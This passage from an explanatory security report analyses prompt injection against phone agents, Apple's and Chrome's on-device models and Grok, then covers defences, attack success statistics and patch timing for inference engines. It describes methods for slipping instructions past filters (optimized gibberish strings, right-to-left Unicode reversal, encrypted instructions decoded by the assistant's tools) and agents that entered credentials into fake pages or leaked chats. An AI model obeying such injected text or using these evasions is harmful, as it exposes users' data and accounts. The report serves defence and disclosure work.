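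The researchers tested this with six models. At opacities of 2% and 5%, every model read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials. However, the text was a neutral sentence, and the trials tested only whether the models could read it. The result shows that an attacker can deliver hidden instructions, but it doesn't show whether the agents would obey them.

Rounded screen corners offer another hiding place. The screenshot is a full rectangle, but the glass cuts off its corners. If the corner has a radius of R pixels, the hidden strip at a distance y from the top has a width of

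w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132. Twelve pixels from the top, the strip is nearly 80 pixels wide, which is enough for a short command in small type. All five agents in the study recognised a command there.

Other tests in the study did measure actions. When the malicious app covered WeChat with a fake login page, all five agents typed the user's credentials into it in all 20 trials. Four of the agents also passed the model's output to the command line of the computer that controlled the phone, without making sure the computer would treat it only as text. Specially written text on the phone's screen could therefore start a program on that computer, and did so in every trial. Developers can fix this with standard programming practice, by treating the model's output as untrusted input.

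Zhang and colleagues tested open-source agents that control the phone through Android's debugging interface, which ordinary users leave switched off. Phone makers' built-in assistants work differently. The victim must also have installed the malicious app and, for some of the attacks, given it permission to draw over other apps.

In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker doesn't need a malicious app and only posts text where an app shows content from other users. Across five agents and ten apps, attack success had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how natural the added text looked. The requested action mattered more than the agent's model. A filter that looks for out-of-place text would therefore miss many successful attacks, and developers would do better to identify and restrict the actions that agents perform too readily.

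### RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model

*Rotten Apples*, from RSAC, which organises a large security conference, describes the best-documented attack on a model that runs on a phone. It assumes an app that uses Apple's built-in model to process e-mails, web pages or PDF documents. The attacker writes part of one such document and wants the app to produce harmful text, such as a phishing message, but can't change the app, the phone or the model.

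As far as RSAC could tell, every request passes through two filters in the operating system. One checks the input before the model runs, and the other checks the answer before the app receives it. If either finds something unsafe, the request fails. An attacker therefore has to get the hidden instruction past the first filter, make the model follow it, and get the answer past the second filter.

For the first task, RSAC used a Neural Exec, a method that one of its researchers had helped develop in 2024. It places one string of characters before the instruction and another after it. A program optimizes the strings by trying changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to carry out the enclosed instruction. The strings look like gibberish to a person. The same pair works with different instructions, so the attacker has to find it only once. It also works in the middle of ordinary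 text that the attacker doesn't control.

For the second task, RSAC used an invisible control character that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, provides for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. The character makes the text after it display from right to left. To show the words "bad word", the attacker asks the model to write the control character followed by "drow dab". The filters check the stored characters and find nothing unsafe, but the user reads "bad word". This trick also often got past the model's own refusal training.

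RSAC then built 100 test prompts. For each, it randomly chose a task for the app, an offensive sentence for the model to produce and a Wikipedia paragraph, and hid the attack inside the paragraph. The model produced the offensive sentence 76 times. With 100 trials, the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be between 67% and 83%.

This success rate is high, but the test was narrow. RSAC assembled the prompts itself and didn't attack any published app. It tested whether the model would output a chosen sentence, and didn't try to steal data or trigger an action. Reversed text helps when a person reads the answer on a screen that applies the control character, but it is less useful if the app passes the answer to another program, which would receive the letters in the wrong order.

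RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might reach health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. That depends on which data and functions each app gives the model, and RSAC didn't test it.

RSAC also estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people used apps exposed to the attack. It counted the reviews of apps that Apple had highlighted and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. The tenfold range in the estimate comes mostly from that guess. RSAC saw no sign that attackers had used the method. Apple strengthened its systems against it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, so the 76% figure is not a measurement of current iPhones.

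### Websites that call Chrome's model

TrendAI found that Chrome doesn't ask for visitors' consent before a website uses its model, so a site can use the model without hijacking anything. This lets the site slow down the visitor's computer, but doesn't give it access to e-mail or files. Prompt injection becomes possible when the site gives the model text from someone else. If a shop has Chrome's model summarise customer reviews, one reviewer can try to change the summary that every visitor sees. The shop may not notice, because the model runs on visitors' computers and leaves nothing in the shop's logs.

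Chrome's local model is more useful to an attacker who has already broken into the computer. Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, controlled it with tools that come with the operating system. Chrome requires one user action before it downloads the model, but a simulated click was enough, and Lucas could also bypass the check entirely. In a simulated break-in, the model read a password from a webcam picture. Lucas used the password to open an encrypted archive, and the model helped sort the contents and prepare a private key for theft. An attacker could do all this with their own model, but installing it or sending the victim's files to a server might attract attention.

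Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* recommend clearly showing people when they are seeing a model's output and letting them review text written for them before it goes to anyone else. A permission prompt for each website would also give users some control over the model. Vargas (2026) reports in *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* that Opera uses such permissions in a preview of a similar feature. The prompts would interrupt users and wouldn't stop an attacker who already controls the computer.

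### Are small models easier to hijack?

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* argues that local models are usually less powerful and therefore worse at telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones. The claim is plausible, but Brave gives no measurement to support it. RSAC's 76% doesn't settle the question either, because RSAC didn't try the same attack on a larger model.

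The phone-agent studies give weak evidence in the other direction. The smallest model that Zhang and colleagues describe, with 9 billion parameters, read the faint text slightly less often than the large commercial models, and an instruction can't hijack a model that can't read or understand it. In *MIRAGE*, the choice of model mattered less than the requested action. A proper test would run the same attacks, with the same tools and number of attempts, on several sizes of one model family trained in the same way.

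A better reason to worry about models on devices is that attackers can practise attacks on their own phones unnoticed, as they can with a copied model. Changing the model or filters on devices also means waiting for users to install an update, whereas a provider can change them on its own server without that wait.

Brave's own two examples suggest that permissions matter more than where the model runs. Its researchers asked Tabstack, Mozilla's cloud service for AI agents, to summarise a web page that contained invisible instructions. The agent opened another site, copied the conversation into a form and submitted it. Mozilla has since fixed the flaw. Cotypist, which runs entirely on a Mac, suggests the next words as the user types. Instructions in a local document made it suggest wrong words and reveal login details in its suggestions, but the suggestions took effect only if the user pressed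 a key to accept them.

### Training, filters and markers

Developers have three main ways to make a hijack less likely. They can train the model on examples of prompt injection so that it learns to ignore injected instructions. They can add a filter, often a second model, that blocks suspicious text. Or they can mark which text the model should trust.

Filters fail when the text they check differs from what the model processes or the user sees. EchoLeak used ordinary business language, and RSAC reversed the letters. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes a third way to get past a filter. The attacker encrypts the instructions and gets the assistant to decrypt them with its own programming tool, so they become readable only after the input filter has checked the page. With this method, researchers could make Grok reveal a user's name, approximate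 location and conversation history when the user asked for a summary of a web page. Filters therefore also have to check the output of an assistant's tools, which adds delay and more chances for a false alarm.

Marking text takes little effort. Spotlighting uses delimiters to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral recommend tags around external e-mails as one of several measures against attacks like EchoLeak. But the model processes the tags the same way as all other text, so they are only another instruction that it may not follow.

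*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to overcome the model's safety training. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Their tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks, or automatic methods that took no account of the defence.

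The new tests used adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence. A program proposes variations of an attack text, scores how close each comes to the attacker's aim, keeps the best and uses them to propose new ones. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and none proved robust.

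The measured strength of spotlighting and prompt sandwiching depends heavily on the test. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, had a success rate as low as 1%. The adaptive search raised it above 95% for both defenses, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the model treats the malicious task as part of the request.

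These attackers had more computing power and better feedback than most criminals would, since Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, not how easily. Someone who e-mails a prompt injection to a stranger who uses Copilot doesn't see how close it came to working, but may be able to buy a subscription and practise on their own account. The 12 defences may still stop careless attackers, so they are worth using if they add little work or expense, but they don't justify giving an assistant more permissions.

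### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to the data, and the assistant has a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model would follow every instruction from the attacker.

Suppose an assistant reads invoices from strangers and enters them in a company's accounts. One call to the model can read each invoice without access to tools or files, and return only a supplier number, a date and an amount. Ordinary software checks that each field has the right form and passes the fields to a second call that can use the accounts. The second call never receives the invoice's text, so instructions in it can't reach the accounts. The invoice can still cause a wrong amount to be entered, and the first call can't answer questions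 that nobody planned for.

Information flow control is a more flexible method, which Brave is adding to its browser. The software records where each piece of data came from and applies rules before the assistant uses a tool. A rule might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an outside e-mail. That rule would also block some legitimate requests, such as sending a contract to the new address a client has just supplied, so the user would have to approve those individually.

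Approval works only if the user knows what they are approving. In the attack on Gemini, the model generated the request for permission, so an attacker who controlled the model could also control what the request said. The application should build the request from the action it is about to carry out, for example by showing "Open bedroom window" with a button that the model can't press. For an e-mail, it should show the real recipient and the attachments. People will stop reading these requests if they appear frequently, so developers should reserve them for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone new.

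| Defence | Main cost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Training; the model may ignore legitimate requests in documents | Search for wording that the training didn't cover |
| Filters | Delay and false alarms | Disguise the text until it has passed the filter |
| Marked text | A few extra tokens | Present the attack as part of the user's task |
| Limited permissions | The assistant can do fewer tasks | Misuse the remaining permissions or falsify answers |
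| Confirmation by the application | Interruptions | Hope that the user approves without reading |

The measures in the first three rows may be enough for an assistant that only summarises text, but one that can send messages or spend money also needs those in the last two.

### One attempt and many

A low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

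P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a 1% success rate has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row, so the chance of succeeding at least once is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Some developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

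These attempts were clearly not independent. If they had been, with a 17.8% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight tries. Some of the test tasks were probably easy to attack while others withstood almost everything, so the formula overstates how much repetition helps in such a test. It can also understate the effect when an attacker learns from each failure. A run of 200 failures doesn't prove that an attack is impossible, since an attack with a true success rate of 1.5% would fail 200 times in a row in about one test out of 20.

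Later models have done better. Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates from Anthropic's June system card of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8 for adaptive attacks on programming tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Their meaning for a developer depends on how Anthropic counted successes. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to hijack in this setting.

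In the same month, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. Its agent tests leave out the additional safeguards that customers get, so the complete service should be harder to attack than the model alone.

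Results on these tests have improved, but a developer can't assume that an attack success rate measured on a programming task applies to an assistant that reads e-mail. The developer has to test the actual assistant, with its own tools and permissions, and let the testers adapt their attacks over many attempts. Limiting the number of attempts an attacker gets also helps. If an assistant opens mail from unknown senders only when the user selects a message, an attacker who sends 100 e-mails might get ten attempts instead of 100. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, this cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to about 10%.

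## Shortening the time between discovery and repair

Developers and operators will miss some flaws however carefully they test. Once someone finds a flaw, the damage depends partly on how quickly a fix reaches the affected machines. An attacker exploited a flaw in one inference engine within 13 hours of a public warning, while Apple took more than five months to protect its on-device model against RSAC's prompt injection.

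### Which dates to record

An operator can see how long each stage of a repair takes by recording six dates for each flaw: discovery, report to the maker, public advisory, first attack, release of a fix, and installation of the fix. The maker controls the time from report to release, and the operator controls the time from release to installation. Installation time differs from one machine to the next, so operators can't get it from a public database.

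In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability tells the maker privately and waits for a fixed period before publishing the details, so that the maker can release a fix first. This period is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) distinguishes zero-day exploitation, which starts on or before the day of publication, from n-day exploitation, which starts later. Fast patching can prevent n-day attacks but comes too late for zero-day ones.

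The disclosure of the attack on Apple's model followed the intended order, although the fix took longer than 90 days. RSAC reported the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released its protections on 24 March 2026. Apple also reviewed RSAC's article before publication.

Operators of LMDeploy had much less time. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, describes a flaw in the engine. Anyone who could send LMDeploy an image link could make it fetch addresses inside the provider's network. GitHub published the advisory in its main database on 21 April 2026, and Sysdig set up a vulnerable decoy server shortly afterwards. An attacker used the flaw against the decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to obtain the machine's cloud credentials, looked for databases behind the engine and probed a function that disconnects parts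 of a cluster from each other.

The 12.5-hour figure depends on when counting starts. An advisory had already appeared in LMDeploy's repository on 18 April, about 84 hours before the attack, but GitHub offers no easy way to search for such advisories. An operator who followed the repository would have had three more days to react. However, a decoy records only attacks on itself, so someone may have attacked another server earlier.

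The table adds four cases from engines discussed earlier. The dates come from CERT/CC for SGLang, The Hacker News and OffSeq for LMCache, *CVE-2026-76850 - LMDeploy Pickle RCE in Disaggregated Serving* for LMDeploy's pickle flaw, and Faisal for llama.cpp.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | Private report, 15 October 2025 | Fix, 24 March 2026 | 160 days |
| LMDeploy, image links | Main advisory, 21 April 2026 | First attack on Sysdig's decoy, 22 April | 12.5 hours |
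| SGLang, six flaws | Advisory, 30 July 2026 | No fix when CERT/CC published | Unknown |
| LMDeploy, pickle | Fix, 19 August 2026 | CVE record, 19 August | Same day |
| LMCache, pickle | Advisory, 7 October 2026 | Fix, by 16 October | At most 9 days |
| llama.cpp, RPC server | Fix, 24 November 2026 | Advisory, 26 November | 2 days |

These cases don't establish a typical repair time. They are well documented partly because they were serious or something went wrong, and their intervals measure different things. Apple's 160 days began with a private report, whereas LMCache's nine days began with public disclosure.

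A new release can also leave other flaws unfixed. The vulnerability database vuln.today lists four more LMCache flaws published on 7 October, one of which lets strangers run commands. It marks the pickle flaw as patched, but not these four. The Hacker News reports that test versions of 0.5.6 had stopped an administration server from listening on every network interface, so the new version may fix more than the database shows. Until operators have checked which flaws it fixes, they should close all of LMCache's ports to outsiders, not just the one in the pickle advisory.

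llama.cpp's users had a fix two days before the announcement, but they may not have known that they needed it. The project released build b12604 on 21 November and b12658 on 24 November, a difference of 54 build numbers in three days. Few operators would install every build, and before the advisory they had little reason to choose that one.

### What larger studies measured

Researchers find evidence of attacks on only a small share of published flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, public exploit code existed for 2.25% to 4.75% of them, depending on the group of software makers. The study detected exploitation within 90 days of publication for only 0.6% of flaws in Chinese firms' software, about half the rate for large firms elsewhere. These are minimum figures, since many attacks leave no public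 evidence. They still suggest a team with limited time should begin with flaws that attackers are known to use and services that strangers can reach.

When exploit code appears, it usually appears soon. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites work by Householder and colleagues on 75,807 CVE entries, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The median delay was 2 days, but the mean was 91. A single long delay can raise the mean this much, as with delays of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 448 days. An operator who planned around the mean would be far too slow for most of these flaws.

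*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that the median delay before exploit code appeared on GitHub fell from 6 days in 2023 and 2024 to 1 day in 2025. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) reports a median of 12 days, but it covered only severe flaws that attackers are known to have used and that have public exploit code. The median therefore depends heavily on which flaws are studied. Public exploit code is also an imperfect sign of attacks, because researchers publish much of it to demonstrate a problem, and some attackers write their own.

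Data on attacks are harder to collect. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, by Charrier and Weiner, covers 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and used by attackers. Attackers first exploited 97 of them (70%) as zero-days. Charrier and Weiner reported an average time to exploitation of five days but warned that the real time was probably shorter, because victims rarely publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter.

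The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock project. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses its data to show that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Part of this fall is due to how the data are collected. The snapshot dates from 1 July 2026, so even a flaw disclosed on 1 January 2025 had been public for only 546 days, and the 2025 median could not have reached 771. Later attacks will raise the recent medians, and the 2026 figure is based on only about 73 flaws. Even so, a median of zero means that at least half of the 2025 flaws in the data had been exploited by the day of disclosure, which left no time to patch them.

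*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability* found that disclosures of flaws more than doubled in 2026, but found no noticeable change so far in how long makers took to fix flaws or attackers took to use them. This is consistent with a fall in these times between 2018 and 2025, but it weakens the claim that the newest models have already made attacks on the typical flaw much faster.

The SGLang and LMCache cases look less typical beside a broader study of repairs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined flaws in the software packages that language-model projects depend on. Developers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. Finding the flaws took far longer, as the median time from introduction to disclosure was 56.2 months. By that standard,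 the LMCache flaw came to light early, after only about a year in the software.

### How patching schedules affect exposure

Suppose attacks begin a hours after an advisory, a fix is already available, and a team installs updates every T hours. The advisory can arrive at any point between two updates. The team is exposed only if the next update is more than a hours away, which has a probability of (T − a)/T. In those cases the exposure lasts (T − a)/2 hours on average. Multiplying the two gives the overall average:

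E = (T − a)² / (2T)

With attacks after 12.5 hours and weekly updates (168 hours), the result is 155.5² / 336, or about 72 hours.

| Updates installed | Chance of any exposure | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 98% | 14.5 days | 29.5 days |
| Every 7 days | 93% | 72 hours | 6.5 days |
| Every day | 48% | 2.8 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Every 12 hours | 0% | 0 | 0 |

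Switching from weekly to daily updates reduces the average exposure by 96%. But the 12.5-hour figure comes from one attack on one decoy, and an attacker still has to find an exposed server before breaking in. If attacks start before the advisory, every row underestimates the exposure.

Daily updates help much less when there is no fix yet. If attackers had started using the LMCache flaw after 12.5 hours, a team with weekly updates would have been exposed for about 12 days on average, and one with daily updates for about 9 days. A team that closed the port within an hour of the advisory would have avoided the exposure. Closing the port first and patching afterwards is therefore better whenever the service can work without outside connections to it.

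LMDeploy's operators couldn't close the port, because the image flaw was in the API that their customers used. Sysdig advises operators who can't upgrade to have a proxy remove or rewrite image links, or to switch off models that accept images. Customers then lose a feature until the next update. Sysdig also recommends two measures that operators can take before anyone finds a flaw. They can set the cloud's metadata service to require a session token, which an attacker can't get through a simple image link, and they can limit the engine's outgoing connections to the storage and logging services it needs.

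Some teams wait to patch a flaw until it appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added a LiteLLM flaw and six others in September. The list helps a team decide what to patch first, but it can't serve as an early warning. For example, LMDeploy's image flaw wasn't on it when Sysdig described the attack.

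### When the update is malicious

Installing every release immediately also carries a risk, because a release may itself contain malware. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that LiteLLM 1.107.0 reached users in October with malware that stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and AI keys. The release was on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, and in Docker images. *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it carried the "latest" tag. A server set to fetch whatever had that tag could have installed the malware without anyone choosing to upgrade. The security company SlowMist recommended locking LiteLLM to version 1.106.2.

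A sensible compromise is to pin each package to an exact version and hold routine releases for a few days, but install a security release as soon as the team has confirmed the advisory and run a short test. An attacker could disguise malware as an urgent security fix, so the team should confirm the advisory through a source other than the package itself. Holding routine releases also means missing repairs that the maker hasn't announced yet, as llama.cpp's users would have for two days.

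The team should also check that the fix works. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability* cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. Operators of SGLang faced this problem when Oligo judged its pickle repairs incomplete.

### Faster discovery, exploits and fixes

AI has made it much easier to search code for flaws. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes the effect on Valkey, an open-source data store. The project published five advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, so the rate rose from about one every four months to almost one a month. Within two weeks, three researchers independently reported the same bug in a rarely used feature. An attacker with similar tools could presumably have found it too.

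More reports don't automatically mean faster repairs, because a handful of Valkey's maintainers have to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write a fix and release it for every supported version. The project has responded by looking for bugs itself, speeding up its releases and changing what it counts as a vulnerability. It used to publish an advisory when a logged-in user could crash the server with a malformed command, even though such a user could often delete the data anyway. The new definition saves time but makes the number of advisories harder to compare from year to year.

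A fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents can now turn a public patch into an attack before users have upgraded. In October it announced a private registry that will provide fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. Users of the registry can upgrade sooner, but everyone else remains vulnerable for longer. The registry is also a new target, since an attacker who gets into it can study the fixes before most users have them.

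Sysdig similarly argues that an advisory as detailed as LMDeploy's is enough for a commercial language model to write an exploit. The advisory named the affected file and parameter, explained the missing check and included the vulnerable code. No public exploit code existed when the attack on the decoy began, but Sysdig doesn't show that the attacker used a language model. The flaw was simple enough for a skilled person to exploit by hand within 12 hours. The case is good evidence that attackers read advisories quickly, but weaker evidence that AI made them faster.

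AI can also write fixes, though it may help less with flaws that involve a model's behaviour. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 2,888 reported flaws in 230 open-source components for language models. Five researchers reviewed them and kept 116 as specific to language models; in 41 of these, the model was part of the problem. The flaws in this collection were substantially harder for automated repair agents to fix than conventional ones. Many flaws in serving software, such as unsafe deserialization and missing logins, are conventional, so AI may speed up those repairs more than repairs for prompt injection.

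### Servers, devices and copied models

A provider can change the software, filters or model on its own servers for all its customers at once. Companies that run an open-source engine have to know they are running it and then install the fix themselves. Sysdig warns that teams often set up model servers without the usual security review, and vulnerability scanners may not cover these tools until long after a flaw becomes public.

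On a device, a repair also can't take effect until the device downloads it. According to Google, Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, so someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks may keep the old model that long. Chrome then downloads the whole new model, because the weights can differ so much between versions that calculating and applying only the changes could be slow. The 4.27 GB file that TrendAI measured takes about 6 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second and almost an hour at 10. Chrome keeps using the old model until the download is complete, then switches without a restart.

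Some of Chrome's functions, such as proofreading, use a small adapter (a set of LoRA weights) on top of the main model, and Chrome checks for new adapter weights every day. Google could perhaps correct a weakness in one of these functions faster by changing its adapter than by replacing the model, but this wouldn't help functions that don't use an adapter.

Websites can't find out which version of the model Chrome has. If a shop learns that an old version is easy to hijack, it can't block only the customers who still have that version, so it has to stop using Chrome's model for everyone or accept the risk. Employers have more control, because Chrome deletes the model when a company policy disables the feature. In an emergency, they can remove the model this way while they wait for an update.

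Apple's protections arrived in operating-system updates, so the wait was longer than 160 days for anyone who didn't install them immediately. If a tenth of the devices that still need an update install it each day, just over half will have it after a week, but about 4% will still lack it after 30 days. A device that no longer receives operating-system updates may never get the fix. When an app contains its own model, the developer has to release the repair, and users have to install the new version of the app or model.

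A model's owner cannot update a stolen copy. Attacks that a thief finds using that copy may still work on the repaired model, especially if the owner changed only the filters around it.

Fixing a weakness in the model's behaviour may require retraining the model and then retesting everything else it does. Adding a filter or narrowing a permission is usually quicker. RSAC says only that Apple "hardened the affected systems", which could mean a change to the model, its filters or both. The 160 days therefore don't measure how long retraining takes.

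### Attacks without a matching defence

Makers can respond faster when researchers have already tested a suitable defence. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence papers on adversarial inputs, which attackers design to make a model give a wrong or harmful answer, although about a third of the attack papers concerned them. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, the subject of only about a quarter of the attack papers.

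A company that discovers its app leaks the model's weights can compare many published defences, even if attackers have broken some of them. But if it discovers that a message can mislead its on-device model, it has to look outside this literature. It could try adversarial training, which adds misleading examples to the training data, or the filters that developers use on servers. It would have to test whether these work on a small quantized model and run within a phone's memory and battery limits.

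Tsiatsikas and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work on running models on devices, and stopped collecting it in December 2025, so the imbalance doesn't mean that nobody works on adversarial inputs. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how good the defences are. The count of defences against theft includes ArrowCloak, which another group broke a year later.

A useful next study would test defences designed for servers on several on-device models, using attacks that adapt to each defence. A maker that receives a report like RSAC's would then know which repair to try first, how much memory it would use, and how much it would slow the model.

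### Publishing before there is a fix

CERT/CC published the six SGLang flaws after failing to coordinate with the maintainers, and JFrog published the LMCache flaw when no fixed version existed. RSAC waited for Apple before publishing. The cases differ mainly in what the people at risk could do without the maker's help.

Operators of SGLang and LMCache could close ports, switch off features and restrict who could connect. Keeping the flaws secret would have denied them that chance and left them vulnerable to anyone else who found the flaws. iPhone owners, however, couldn't change Apple's filters. If RSAC had published after 90 days, on 13 January 2026, attackers would have had 70 days to use the method before Apple's fix. App developers could have stopped giving strangers' text to the model during that time, but many would have had to remove a feature, and users couldn't easily have told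 which apps were safe.

Publishing a flaw does attract attackers. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bilge and Dumitras identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study covers few flaws, and the largest increase isn't typical, but it shows why a finder should hesitate to publish details that victims can't act on.

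The same study shows that secrecy doesn't guarantee safety, since attackers were already using all 18 flaws. AI-assisted searching makes independent discovery more likely. If someone else has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in a given week, the chance that nobody finds it in 13 weeks is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. At 20% a week, it falls to 5%. Nobody has measured the rate for inference engines, but three reports of one Valkey bug within two weeks suggest that it can be high. This favors deadlines shorter than 90 days, although maintainers who already have too many reports may be unable to meet them.

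Public pressure may sometimes speed up repairs. SGLang's maintainers didn't answer CERT/CC about the chat-template flaw in April, but merged a fix nine days after the advisory. LMCache also had a fix within nine days. In both cases, the maintainers may already have been working on a fix, so these dates don't show that publication caused it.

When a finder has to publish a vulnerability without a fix, the first notice can name the affected versions, the ports to close and the features to disable, but leave out the exact line of code. This gives operators most of what they need and makes an attack somewhat harder to write. Leaving out the line helps less with open-source software, because an attacker can use AI to search the named component, and it helps little once the repaired code is public.

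The notice should also explain how to recognise an attack. The Hacker News points out that JFrog's advisory gave LMCache's operators no way to tell whether someone had already broken in. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* examined 45 flaws and found published rules for detecting attacks in system logs for 37 of them. For 33 of those, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. An operator who patched during those three weeks would have stopped new attacks but might not have noticed an intruder already inside. After a long exposure, the operator should therefore replace any passwords and keys that the server could read, even if the logs show nothing unusual.
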